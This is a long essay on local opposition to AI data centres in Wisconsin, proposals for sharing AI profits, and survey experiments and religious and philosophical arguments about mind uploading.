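Janesville, a city of 66,000, had better reasons than most to want a data centre. General Motors employed 7,000 people there at its peak and left in 2008. Its 250-acre site is still contaminated, under a cap of concrete and asphalt. According to the City of Janesville's *Initial Data Center Insights*, more than ten possible projects in five years went no further than an initial review, mainly because of the time and cost of a clean-up. The city then applied for a $20 million federal grant. After the Trump administration cancelled the grant programme, officials looked for a data centre developer (Willson, 2026, *No one wanted to redevelop this polluted property. Then came AI*).

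Viridian Partners, a Colorado company, offered to buy the land, clean it up for about $30 million and build an $8 billion campus. The campus would need up to 800 megawatts, about as much as all the homes in the Milwaukee area. Viridian predicted 600 permanent jobs, or one for every $13 million invested. In November 2025 its director of development estimated 1,200 construction jobs (Wisconsin Public Radio's *Janesville Moves Forward With Data Center Plans* (2025)), but by the following March the estimate was 13,000. The larger figure may include the same job once for each year it lasts.

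Supporters also expected property taxes for the schools and the city. In DeForest, a village near Madison, the developer of a $12 billion project guaranteed enough taxable property to bring in about $12 million a year. As a rough guide, the same ratio in Janesville would have meant about $8 million a year, or $120 per resident.

More than twenty residents spoke against the plan at a council meeting on 10 November 2025, but the council approved a non-binding letter of intent by five votes to two. Ray Jewell, a pastor whose father worked at the plant, lives less than a mile from the site. He worried about water use, light and round-the-clock noise. He has Parkinson's disease, which makes his ears ring constantly. Cathy Erdman, a firefighter, feared that the city would depend on the AI industry as it had once depended on General Motors.

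Residents also feared higher electricity bills, and whether they were right depends on the contract. A utility with a large new customer may have to build power stations and lines, and regulators usually let it recover the cost from everyone it serves. If the data centre pays too little or closes early, households pay the rest. If it pays more than it costs to supply, their bills can fall. Janesville's city manager, Kevin Lahner, was willing to consider the project but said Wisconsin still lacked a law making data centres pay all their own costs. The fear has already proved reasonable in other states. The country's largest grid operator, which does not cover Wisconsin, announced that demand from data centres would add more than $6 billion to consumers' costs over three years.

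Opponents had petitioned for a referendum, and in January 2026 the city clerk certified 3,927 signatures, according to Ballotpedia. In the spring, voters elected two opponents of the project to the council, which allowed the letter of intent to expire in June. Even the Chamber of Commerce withdrew its support. In September the city adopted a 12-month moratorium on data centres (*APECS Data Center Campus*, in Baxtel's industry directory). The referendum passed in November with 62.8% of the vote (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). Any plan worth more than $450 million for the site now needs the voters' approval.

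Viridian said in July that it hoped to revive the project, but Baxtel now lists it as withdrawn. The dispute has also spread within the county. *Citizens push back on possible data center in Town of Beloit* (Bence, 2026) reports that residents there were demanding protections in June before another possible data centre went ahead. Janesville still has 250 contaminated acres and nobody to clean them up. Business groups warn that the new rule will send investors elsewhere. It could well deter some, because a large factory would also need a public vote.

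### Growth without jobs

Janesville's opponents expected the data centre to bring a lot of investment but few jobs, and many people expect the same of AI as a whole. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online survey of more than 7,300 adults in October. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. In another national survey that month, reported in *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), 83% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 68% expected most jobs to pay too little for a decent life.

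People worry less about their own jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of workers were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Half the workers in the October survey were very confident they could adapt their skills to their current job.

Employees' pay and benefits have fallen from about 58% of American gross domestic income in 1970 to roughly half today. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the main cause. AI could still lower the share further, because companies are spending heavily on machines that take few people to run.

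The evidence on employment is less clear. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations. Yale's Budget Lab studied the whole labour market that year and found no clear disruption. AI has improved so much since then that neither result is a good guide to what it can replace now. In an August 2026 survey, over a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had, but the share who lost jobs themselves could be much smaller, since many people may know the same dismissed worker.

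The data centre building boom currently employs many people. Construction accounted for half of Wisconsin's new non-farm jobs, according to *Data Centers Power Wisconsin Construction Boom Despite Public Backlash* (Schulz, 2026). Most of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

### Whether the protests are about AI

Sceptics can reply that people have always fought large developments near their homes, and data centres are no different from quarries or warehouses. Opponents' own reasons support this. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when Fox News asked people in July why they opposed data centres, they cited energy and water most often and dislike of AI far less. Data centres also serve video streaming and social media, which few protesters want to abolish. Balch objected to the Caledonia project's finances and scale.

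Some opponents do link data centres to their worries about AI. Jewell, a longtime Republican, told Willson that the proposed data centre and his concerns about AI had made him look elsewhere politically. Jael Holzman, who covers the protests for Heatmap, thinks people are unusually angry about these projects because of what AI might do to their jobs and to the world. Opponents may also understate these concerns in public, because a zoning board can act on noise or water but not on AI's effect on jobs.

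Heatmap's polls show that support for data centres has fallen among voters of every party, and that over the past year even Republicans turned against them on balance. Fear of AI grew during that period, but so did electricity bills and the size of the projects, so the timing does not show whether fear of AI caused the decline. A better test would ask some people about a data centre for AI and others about a factory that used the same land, power and water.

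Local burdens probably start most of these disputes, and AI makes them harder to resolve, but I can't be confident of this without such a test.

Someone who expects to lose work to AI is unlikely to accept a noisy data centre nearby for its sake. Complaints about job losses and noise are both distributive, because other people take the profit.

### Whether refusals slow AI or move it

Microsoft lost its site in Caledonia but kept building in the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant. It finished its first data centre there in June 2026 and started a second, and the village board has approved up to 15 (Lehr (2026), in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*). Other developers have changed their plans in response to public opposition. Three weeks after the November votes, the village of Johnson Creek was considering a smaller data centre, which its developer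 promised would use far less power and water than the largest sites (Schulz (2026), in *Johnson Creek Weighs Smaller Data Center In Era Of Big Backlash*). John Heathcoat moved his lace factory to Devon after the Luddites wrecked his machines, and AI companies have many more places to move to than he did.

The figure of $130 billion in delayed or blocked projects overstates the industry's losses, because it combines delays with cancellations and because a developer may propose several sites when it needs only one.

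Moving still takes time, because few sites have cheap land, water and a connection to the grid. Willson reports that connections have become scarce in Virginia, which is one reason developers turned to the Midwest. If enough Midwestern towns refuse them, developers will have to pay more, wait longer or build abroad. A statewide moratorium would be harder to avoid than a local one, and 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. So far, though, companies in the Wisconsin cases have moved or shrunk their projects, which would satisfy residents who only object to a data centre nearby but not those who hope to stop superintelligence. There is no good evidence that refusals have delayed an AI model.

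### Proposals for sharing the gains

In the Blue Rose survey, 12,000 Americans imagined a world in which machines did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports that the most popular answer to who should own the AI and robots was that every citizen should own an equal share. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more favourable to private ownership, but more of them still preferred broad sharing. People who support equal ownership in an imagined economy may not support taking over companies now. In the October survey on the meaning of work, 59% agreed that wealth from AI should be widely shared and 60% agreed that workers must adapt without expecting outside help, so at least 19% agreed with both.

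A government could acquire stakes in AI companies and hold them in a public fund. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed something similar in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and every adult would receive an annual payment from the fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. A public stake would grow with the companies, so citizens would benefit if AI succeeded. But it would also give the government a reason to protect the profits of companies it is supposed to regulate.

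Taxing AI profits would partly avoid that conflict, and the government could spend the money on dividends, wages or schools. However, companies can move profits to countries with lower taxes, and those spending heavily on data centres may report little profit for years. Tax officials would also have to separate Microsoft's AI profits from its profits on office software.

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach a substantial fraction of the world's output. A company might agree because the promise would cost it almost nothing unless it became richer than any company in history.

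Suppose a company has pledged a fifth of any annual profits above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $2.4 trillion would owe a fifth of the remaining $1.2 trillion, or $240 billion. That is about $29 a year for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about $700 if shared only among 340 million Americans, which is roughly three days' pay for a typical full-time worker. Replacing wages would take a pledge of a much larger share or far larger profits. A dividend paid only to Americans would also give nothing to a call-centre worker in the Philippines who lost her job to the company's software.

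A company can also easily change a voluntary promise before it has to pay anything. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead. That stake could become very valuable, but the public had no vote on the exchange.

### Work and a say

DeForest is the closest there is to a test of whether money would settle the complaint. Besides $12 million a year in taxes, the developer, QTS, offered tens of millions of dollars for the local river, affordable housing and other needs, with protections for neighbours and electricity customers. A researcher at the nonpartisan Wisconsin Policy Forum said other agreements did not include such terms. The taxes would have come to $1,000 a year for each of the village's 12,000 residents, though part would have gone to schools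 and other public bodies. The village dropped the project within three weeks of announcing the offer (Kertscher 2026, *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*).

The test was a poor one, however, because many residents may have rejected the project without weighing the money. Officials had been meeting the developer for seven months before they told the public, and residents were furious when they found out. Misinformation about data centres was also circulating, and few people paid attention to the agreement.

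Developers could easily have avoided secrecy, but some seem to depend on it. In Columbia County, a company abandoned a $10 billion proposal after the town chair insisted on a public process (Kertscher 2026, *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped*). Stephanie Justice, of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said voters in November were "tired of being cut out". The Janesville and Port Washington measures fit her explanation, because they give residents a vote without banning anything. A developer who approached residents early with good terms could still win that vote.

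The wish for work is harder to satisfy. In the October survey, 70% of workers said their job was very or extremely important to their sense of meaning and purpose. Ramamurti reports that people preferred a jobs guarantee, in which the government offers work to anyone who needs it, to an unconditional basic income. Fewer than 30% welcomed a world in which AI did most of the work and they could pursue their interests, even among young people and non-voters, who liked the idea most. This is consistent with the later Blue Rose poll, in which most people rejected a world without work.

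People may say this partly because they doubt that a government would keep paying them. But people who receive money often keep working. A 2017 study of Swedish lottery winners found that they reduced their earnings from work only modestly. The winners still had jobs that somebody needed done, however. If machines could do everything better and more cheaply, a jobs guarantee might give people a wage and a routine but no sense of being useful and no bargaining power.

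Local votes give people some power, but only over what is built locally. Janesville's residents can keep a data centre off the old General Motors site, but they have no vote on what Microsoft runs in Mount Pleasant or whose work it replaces.

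## Experiments on why people approve or condemn mind uploading

Nobody can observe an upload, so researchers describe uploading in a story and ask people to judge the story. Most of this work comes from one group at the University of Helsinki, led by Michael Laakasuo. In its studies, people condemned uploading more strongly if they valued purity, were easily disgusted by sex or believed in an afterlife, and less strongly if they enjoyed science fiction. Most of these links are small, and in the group's largest sample the average verdict was close to neutral.

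### A story about a scientist

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. All the participants read a short story based on a procedure that the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines, which travel to his brain and replace his neurons one at a time while a computer copies what each neuron does. After replacing the last neuron, the machines shut down and his body falls limp to the floor. He then wakes up inside the computer.

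Participants rated statements about the scientist from 1 to 7, for example that he had acted irresponsibly, that the law should forbid what he did, or that there was nothing wrong with it. The researchers averaged these ratings into a single score for condemnation or approval and compared it with participants' answers to questionnaires on their values, personality and tastes. They had no firm predictions about uploading and called the work exploratory.

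Two of the studies also randomly varied the story. In one, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the other, he swallowed the machines in a capsule, his heart either stopped or kept beating, and the story either described his feelings afterwards or left them out. None of these changes made a detectable difference. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people who condemn uploading object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. They may be right, but only about 40 people read about each destination, so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

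### Purity, disgust and science fiction

Purity norms are moral rules against defiling the body or what people hold sacred or natural. One questionnaire measured how strongly participants held these norms by asking, for instance, how far they agreed that chastity is an important virtue. A second measured enthusiasm for science fiction. In all four studies, both scores predicted how participants judged the scientist, after the researchers accounted for the other predictors they kept in the analysis.

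| Study | Participants | Extra condemnation per point of purity | Extra condemnation per point of science fiction interest | Variation explained by all the predictors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans recruited online | 0.25 | −0.10 | 20% |
| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | 0.27 | −0.24 | 31% |
| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | 0.27 | −0.29 | 32% |
| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students, online | 0.14 | −0.21 | 9% |

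All the scales run from 1 to 7. In the first three studies, someone who scored 6 on purity would, on average, condemn the scientist about one point more than someone who scored 2. Among the students, the gap would be about half a point. Even in the library samples, the factors the researchers measured did not account for roughly two-thirds of the variation between people.

In Studies 2 and 3, participants also rated how disgusting they would find various experiences, such as overhearing strangers having sex or stepping in dog mess. Each additional point of sexual disgust went with 0.20 points more condemnation among the library participants and 0.17 among the students, on top of the effect of purity. Disgust at germs and dirt did not predict condemnation, so participants were probably not recoiling from machines in the bloodstream. On average they found the scientist's behaviour only mildly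 disgusting, rating it below 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

It is unclear why sexual disgust should matter. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who hate being treated as sexual objects may also dislike treating a mind as an object to move about. Conservatism could also explain the link, because conservatives tend to be more easily disgusted by sex and warier of change. But in a later study, the same group still found the link after accounting for participants' politics.

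The 2018 paper connects its findings to the view of Leon Kass, a critic of IVF, that repugnance can be a form of wisdom. The studies cannot show whether Kass was right, because a judgement that begins in disgust may still be correct, and enjoying science fiction is not evidence that uploading is harmless.

Older participants condemned uploading more, by about 0.2 points per decade of age, but most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for values and disgust. The researchers think that growing up with books and films about uploading makes people more accepting. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) mention in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* that one of their earlier surveys also linked science fiction with approval. But people who already like the idea of leaving their bodies may seek out such stories. Much of this fiction is also bleak, so if it does make people more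 accepting, it probably doesn't do so by making the future look pleasant.

### Religion in two countries

Religious Americans condemned the scientist more than other Americans did, even after the researchers accounted for purity and science fiction. In the first Finnish sample, religiosity made no difference once they accounted for moral values. Laakasuo and colleagues say this failed to replicate the American result, and suggest that religion means something different in secular Finland.

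The researchers' own figures show a smaller contrast between the United States and Finland. Before the analysis accounted for moral values, each additional point of religiosity was associated with 0.18 more points of condemnation in both countries. Afterwards, the figure was about 0.1 in the United States and close to zero in Finland, but the Finnish sample was small and the margins of error overlap. Religious Finns did condemn uploading more than other Finns, apparently because they cared more about purity and authority.

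Religion does not always lead to condemnation either. The Mormon Transhumanist Association is one of the older groups that advocate uploading.

### Fear of death and attitudes to suicide

Study 2 also asked participants how much they feared death and what they thought of suicide. People who were anxious about death were more accepting of uploading, and so were people who condemned suicide. The researchers had expected those who condemn suicide to condemn uploading as well, since the scientist gives up his body. Each additional point on either scale went with a rise of 0.15 points in approval, and the two together explained about 5% of the variation.

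Laakasuo and colleagues infer that participants saw uploading as a way to prolong life rather than a way to die. If so, the result makes sense, because someone who fears death, or thinks it wrong to end one's own life, has a reason to welcome a way to avoid dying.

This is plausible for fear of death, although the effect was small and no longer statistically significant in the final analysis. The result on suicide may be a mistake. All four statements on the suicide questionnaire favoured allowing it, for example that people should have the right to take their own lives, and a higher score meant more approval, according to the paper's description of its methods. If the researchers used the scores as described, people who were more accepting of suicide were also more accepting of uploading.

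They may have reversed the scores without mentioning it, but another of their results fits the simpler reading better. The link with suicide shrank by about half when they accounted for moral values, including purity. People who value purity tend to condemn both suicide and uploading, so accounting for it should weaken the link if acceptance of one goes with acceptance of the other, and strengthen it if condemning suicide makes people more accepting of uploading. The simpler reading is also less surprising, because someone who thinks people own their lives could easily support both a right to suicide and a right to upload.

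### Utilitarians and Machiavellians

Some writers on AI safety worry that ruthless people would be especially keen to upload themselves and would use their new abilities to dominate everyone else. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of this among 1,007 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

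Participants completed a questionnaire on three unpleasant traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (calculating self-interest and a readiness to manipulate others). They also judged 12 dilemmas, most of which involved killing or injuring one person to save others. In one, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workmen is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. People who find this acceptable give the utilitarian answer, which puts the number of lives saved above the rule against killing.

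People who gave more utilitarian answers approved of uploading more, with a correlation of 0.26. The researchers suggest that utilitarians see death as a waste of future happiness. Machiavellianism had a weaker correlation with approval, 0.18, and explains about 3% of the variation. If we divided people at the average on both measures, about 56% of the more Machiavellian half would be above average in approval, compared with 44% of the less Machiavellian half.

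The researchers preregistered a prediction that psychopathy would be linked to people's views on mind uploading. The link was weak and disappeared after a minor adjustment to their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism instead, which fitted better, and they acknowledge that this part of the analysis was exploratory. Because they found this result only after their original prediction had failed, it needs to be confirmed in a new sample, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

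The wording of the story suggests another explanation, that manipulative people may simply care less about permits. The story's hero, Henry Willington, would need a permit to experiment on a human being, but permits take a long time and he is confident that his method is safe, so he goes ahead without one. Participants then rated whether he had acted correctly and whether he deserved punishment. Many people who would welcome uploading might still condemn a researcher who ignored the rules on human experiments. Since participants were judging what Henry did to himself, their answers are also weak evidence about who would want to be uploaded first.

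### Belief in an afterlife

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, analysed the same 1,007 people's answers to questions about life after death and the meaning of their own lives. On the seven-point scale, average approval was 4.58 among the 298 people who thought the conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among the 369 who were unsure, and 3.91 among the 340 who believed it survives. The average for the whole sample works out at 4.2, slightly above neutral. Judging from these averages and their margins of error, belief in an afterlife explains only about 3% of the variation in approval.

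People who expect to survive death have little need for uploading, but that does not explain why they would condemn it. As the paper points out, most people do not need glasses, and nobody condemns those who wear them. The paper suggests that believers think God should decide when a life ends, which would make it wrong to shorten a life or extend it artificially. This is a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants for their reasons. They also asked about the afterlife only after participants had judged Henry, so the story could have influenced some of their answers about it.

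People who felt more strongly that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved of uploading less. Approval fell by 0.18 points for each additional point on the scale measuring this feeling, and the pattern held among both believers and unbelievers. These people may expect to leave a legacy and so feel less need to live for ever, or they may regard their bodies as sacred. Having clear goals, or feeling that one's life makes sense, made no difference to approval once the researchers accounted for the sense of mattering.

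The table compares the correlations with approval that the two papers report. The percentages overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Measure | Correlation with approval | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | 10% |
| Utilitarian judgement | 0.26 | 7% |
| Sense that one's life matters | −0.19 | 4% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | 3% |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 2% |
| Disgust at germs | −0.08 | 1% |
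| Narcissism | −0.01 | 0% |

Because both papers use the same participants, the second does not independently confirm the first. Nearly two-thirds of the sample called themselves atheists or agnostics, so it included relatively few of the people most likely to object on religious grounds.

### The "Afterlives" website

Thornton and colleagues built a website called "Afterlives" to get people to think about uploading at length. It uses clips from a television comedy and a video game to follow two fictional uploads. Nathan, from the comedy *Upload*, lives as an avatar in a luxurious virtual resort. Simon, from the game *Soma*, wakes up in an undersea base long after his brain scan and finds that he can be copied. The 128 participants, mostly recruited through Prolific, spent an average of 71 minutes on the site and answered questions as the stories unfolded.

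By the end, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying. In Thornton's online survey of 82 people in 2020, just over a quarter had said they would, and almost twice as many had said they would not. Thornton and colleagues conclude that favourability towards uploading has risen significantly, but the comparison is poor evidence that public opinion has changed. The two surveys asked different people, and the earlier respondents were mainly from the United Kingdom, according to that survey's record. With samples this small, chance alone could produce a gap of this size. The later group had also just spent more than an hour with two likeable characters, and no control group answered the questions without seeing the stories.

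The study is more useful on what people hope for and fear. When participants chose the top three attractions of uploading from a list, being there for loved ones after death came first by a wide margin, ahead of greater happiness and freedom from pain. Just over half wanted a physical body after uploading, although a robot body did not appeal to most of them, and few wanted to be an avatar. Just under a quarter did not want extra life, including one who saw "a charm in becoming compost", while 41% preferred a fixed term of their own choosing and over a third preferred immortality.

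Participants also ranked their worries, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Mental abuse or torture scored highest, with 95 points. Conflict with religious or spiritual beliefs scored 64, and access only for the rich and powerful scored 49.

These rankings depend on how finely the list divides each kind of worry. Fears of torture, hacking, hardware failure and the survival of evil minds total 239 points. Conflict with religion, conflict with natural laws and the belief that life should be finite total 151. Unequal access and the question of who would own an uploaded mind total 113. If the worry that life would lose its meaning counts as a claim about what human beings are meant to be, the second total rises to 222, close to the total for fears. All three grounds for refusing uploading were common in this group, but their order is uncertain.

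### Condemning it, refusing it and banning it

A person can think uploading is wrong without wanting to ban it, or decline to upload without thinking it wrong. The Helsinki score combines moral condemnation with support for a ban, because it averages answers about morality and the law. It largely leaves out whether participants would choose to upload themselves. Thornton and colleagues concentrated on that choice rather than on prohibition.

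*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys in which the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, questioned 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Majorities also favoured bans on robot-human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans. Yet 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect. People can oppose creating a kind of mind and still think it should be treated decently if it exists, and they might feel the same about uploads.

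Those respondents agreed or disagreed with statements. As with superintelligence, support for a ban is very different when people can choose strict rules instead. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, asked each of 5,556 Americans to judge one hypothetical technology, either an implant or a genetic change. The researchers randomly varied whether it improved looks, health or productivity, whether it restored or enhanced a normal ability, and how bad the side effects could be.

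About 53% said they would use the technology they read about. Among those offered better health or productivity, about 28% would refuse it whatever the benefit. But most of those who would never use it did not want to stop others from using it. Only about 6% of all respondents wanted to prohibit the technology, while 44% wanted it legal under strict control and 32% wanted moderate regulation.

The people who refused a technology however large its benefit seem to have objected on principle. Describing a technology as an enhancement instead of a treatment raised the share of such refusals by about nine percentage points, while severe side effects raised it by 3.5 points. In their own words, these respondents mentioned moral boundaries and human nature far more often than people who would use the technology. Earlier surveys also found resistance to enhancement. Thornton and colleagues cite a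 2016 Pew survey in which about two-thirds of Americans were worried about brain implants for healthy people and would not want one.

If people think about uploading in the same way, many of those who condemn Henry would still let others do what he did. But uploading is much more drastic than an implant. The patient's body dies, and the result is a new kind of being that might claim property or a vote, so people who would never upload could still have reasons to stop others. Support for a ban could therefore be well above 6%.

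### What a better study would measure

The Helsinki and "Afterlives" studies and Thornton's earlier survey questioned about 2,200 people in total, but none had a nationally representative sample. Participants stopped at a library desk, answered an email or signed up to a research website, so they were probably more curious than average. A better study would recruit at random in several countries, including some where most people are Buddhist, Hindu or Muslim.

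It would also vary more of the story. In the Helsinki studies, the details that researchers changed at random had no detectable effect, and the findings that link participants' traits to condemnation are correlational. The story also gives participants little reason to raise two of the three objections. Henry risks only himself and nobody has to pay, so a participant who worries about dangerous uploads or about immortality for billionaires has nothing to react to, which makes it unsurprising that purity and disgust stand out.

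Researchers could tell some participants that regulators had approved the procedure after years of safe trials, and others that Henry had skipped the permits. They could also vary whether uploading was free to everyone or available only to the rich, and whether the original body survived. If most opponents changed their minds after reading the safety evidence, their objection would have been based mainly on fear. If they changed their minds when uploading was free to everyone, it would have been distributive. Opponents who objected to every version would be the most likely to think uploading wrong in itself, although some might not believe the story.

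After the story, participants should answer separately whether uploading is wrong, whether they would do it themselves, and whether the law should forbid it. Participants give up nothing by answering, so researchers could also let them divide a small sum of money between a charity that supports brain emulation and one that campaigns against it, much as Waytz and Young did with Golden Rice. The same people could answer again a few years later, for example after scientists have emulated a mouse brain. That would be a better test of whether familiarity changes minds than asking people how much science fiction they read.

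## Religious and fairness objections to uploading, and the replies

Experiments can show who dislikes uploading, but not whether their reasons are good. Christian critics argue that a person is a body as well as a mind, that scanning a living brain would kill its owner, and that uploading is an imitation of the resurrection. Some of these objections depend on religious doctrine, while the rest depend on what makes someone the same person over time, which also divides people who have no religion. Complaints about fairness would remain even if uploading worked, because the rich might escape death first, the long-lived might never give up power, and companies might exploit copies of people.

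### Body and soul

In March 2026, two months before Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, the Vatican published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. The commission's documents have less authority than an encyclical. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* calls the transhumanist quest for immortality a presumption "both naive and arrogant". It also criticises the idea that self-awareness is a set of information that could be moved to digital media more durable than flesh, though it never names uploading.

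The commission bases its case against such a transfer on Catholic teaching about what a person is. In that teaching, the soul organises matter into a living human body, and a person is the two together, so "corporeality is essential to the identity of the person". On this view, a computer running a copy of someone's memories would have neither that person's body nor the soul that gave the body life. The commission compares the wish to escape the body to Gnosticism, an ancient movement that sought salvation by freeing people from matter. Roland Chia, a Protestant theologian in Singapore, makes much the same argument in an article for the Ethos Institute (2022). He points out that Christians expect God to raise their bodies, not merely to keep their souls alive.

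Defenders of uploading reply that a person is a pattern. Hans Moravec, whose procedure the Helsinki researchers adapted, called everything else "mere jelly". The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that the body replaces about 98% of its atoms every few years, so nobody can be identical to any particular collection of matter. The arrangement that stores memories and character lasts, and a computer could in principle carry the same arrangement.

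The point about atoms proves less than the foundation needs. A living body replaces its atoms a few at a time while staying alive as one organism, but destructive scanning kills the organism. Someone who believes that she is a living human animal can accept all the facts about atoms and still expect the scan to kill her.

A few Christians come close to the pattern view. In *AI and the Afterlife*, a report for the Christian think tank Theos, Mladin (2024) quotes the physicist and priest John Polkinghorne, who described the soul as an "information-bearing pattern" in which the body's matter is organised. Polkinghorne expected God to remember this pattern and give it a new body. If he was right, new matter can carry the same person, and believers would need another reason to say that a computer could not.

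Mladin argues that people's relationships and surroundings help make them who they are, so uploading a person would mean uploading the whole web of connections around them, which only God could store. By the same reasoning, emigrants and widows would become different people when they lose a large part of their connections, but they remain the same people.

A more practical objection comes from research on how the body shapes thought. Lorrimar (2019), in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, explains that many abstract ideas grow out of physical experience. People speak of a warm welcome, for example, because being held by someone affectionate warms them. A mind without a body might gradually stop understanding such ideas, and the physicist Michio Kaku has warned that it could go mad, like a prisoner in solitary confinement. In reply, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom,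 who both support uploading, propose giving uploads simulated bodies, and Lorrimar grants that an upload would at least remember having had a real one. Her evidence suggests that engineers would have to simulate much more than a brain, perhaps including the nerves of the gut, but it does not show that simulating the brain would be a mistake.

The International Theological Commission also fears that contempt for bodily limits will turn into contempt for disabled people, whose lives show that dependence is part of being human. The danger is real when enthusiasts call the body "meat". But people can want to escape an illness without feeling contempt for those who have it, and a paralysed patient might especially want to upload.

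No experiment could test whether God gives each person a soul. But philosophers called animalists argue on secular grounds that a person is a living body, as did the MIT researcher who said she was her body as much as her thoughts.

### Killing the patient

If the software is not the patient, then anyone who destroys a living brain by scanning it has killed the patient, and a patient who asks for the scan has chosen suicide. Catholic teaching forbids both. The commission does not discuss scanning, but it says of God, "Only He can decide who is born and who dies".

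The simplest reply is to wait until the patient has died. The Brain Preservation Foundation wants to preserve brains at the end of life and let later generations scan them. The Catholic Church already allows people to donate their bodies to science, so it would have little reason to object to this as killing. But brains begin to decay within minutes of death. In 2018 the American company Nectome proposed to avoid this by pumping preservatives into terminally ill patients under anaesthetic, which would have killed them, and it relied on assisted-dying laws to make this legal. A Catholic would have to refuse the procedure however good the prospects of revival, while someone who accepts assisted dying might think it a reasonable gamble for a patient with a week to live.

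Supporters can also deny that uploading kills the patient. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the heart and all electrical activity in the brain stop, and nobody thinks a patient who wakes up the next day was killed. An upload would also wake up with the same memories. But the surgical patient wakes up with the same brain, so the comparison persuades only people who already think a person can survive having their brain replaced.

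Chia borrows a test from Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion. A patient has a painful, incurable disease. Her doctor copies her brain into a computer, then offers her a lethal injection, since the copy can carry on with her memories and character. Few people in her position would want the injection. Destructive scanning avoids this choice because no patient remains to refuse, but that hardly makes the outcome better for the patient.

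Kurzweil hopes to avoid the problem by replacing the brain bit by bit, so that people would upload themselves "gradually, never quite noticing the transfer". The argument is that if replacing one neuron with a perfect substitute cannot kill anyone, neither can replacing the next. But the same reasoning would imply that plucking out hairs one at a time never makes a man bald, which is false. Gradual replacement might still kill the person, even if no one could identify the moment of death.

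### Two copies of one person

Making several copies raises a problem of logic. Suppose a technician runs two uploads, A and B, from one scan. A can be in pain while B is not, so they are different individuals and cannot both be the patient. Nothing favours one over the other, so it seems that neither is the patient. It is then hard to see why a single upload made in exactly the same way would be the patient.

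Some philosophers reply that an upload would be the patient only if there were no second copy, which makes a person's survival depend on whether a technician runs a file twice. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about whether someone in the future will have their memories, character and intentions, not about identity itself. On his view, a patient with two such successors has something about as good as ordinary survival. The foundation accepts that both copies would be "you" at first and would then grow apart, like twins. That position is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary belief that there can be only one of each person.

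Religious philosophers use the same kind of puzzle to reach the opposite conclusion. Richard Swinburne, a Christian, imagines a surgeon transplanting the two halves of a brain into two bodies. Even if we knew everything about the halves, we would not know which of the resulting people, if either, was the original. Swinburne concludes that a person must be something more than a brain, namely a soul.

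In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which questioned philosophers mostly in English-speaking countries, 54% leaned towards the view that replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27% towards survival. About two-thirds of the philosophers surveyed leaned towards atheism, so religious doctrine cannot explain most of this scepticism. Opinion was closer on a machine that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter (40% death, 35% survival), so some philosophers seem to object more to becoming software than to being copied.

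### A counterfeit resurrection

Christians expect God to raise the dead, and Mladin describes uploading as a technological version of that hope. In both cases, people hope to escape a body that decays. But Christians see the new body as a gift from God and eternal life as a better kind of life, in communion with him, whereas transhumanists hope to lengthen life by their own efforts. The International Theological Commission contrasts the Christian hope of sharing in God's life with "transhumanist self-deification". Chia adds that the resurrection would be wholly new and only God could bring it about, while predictions of uploading are based on powers people already have.

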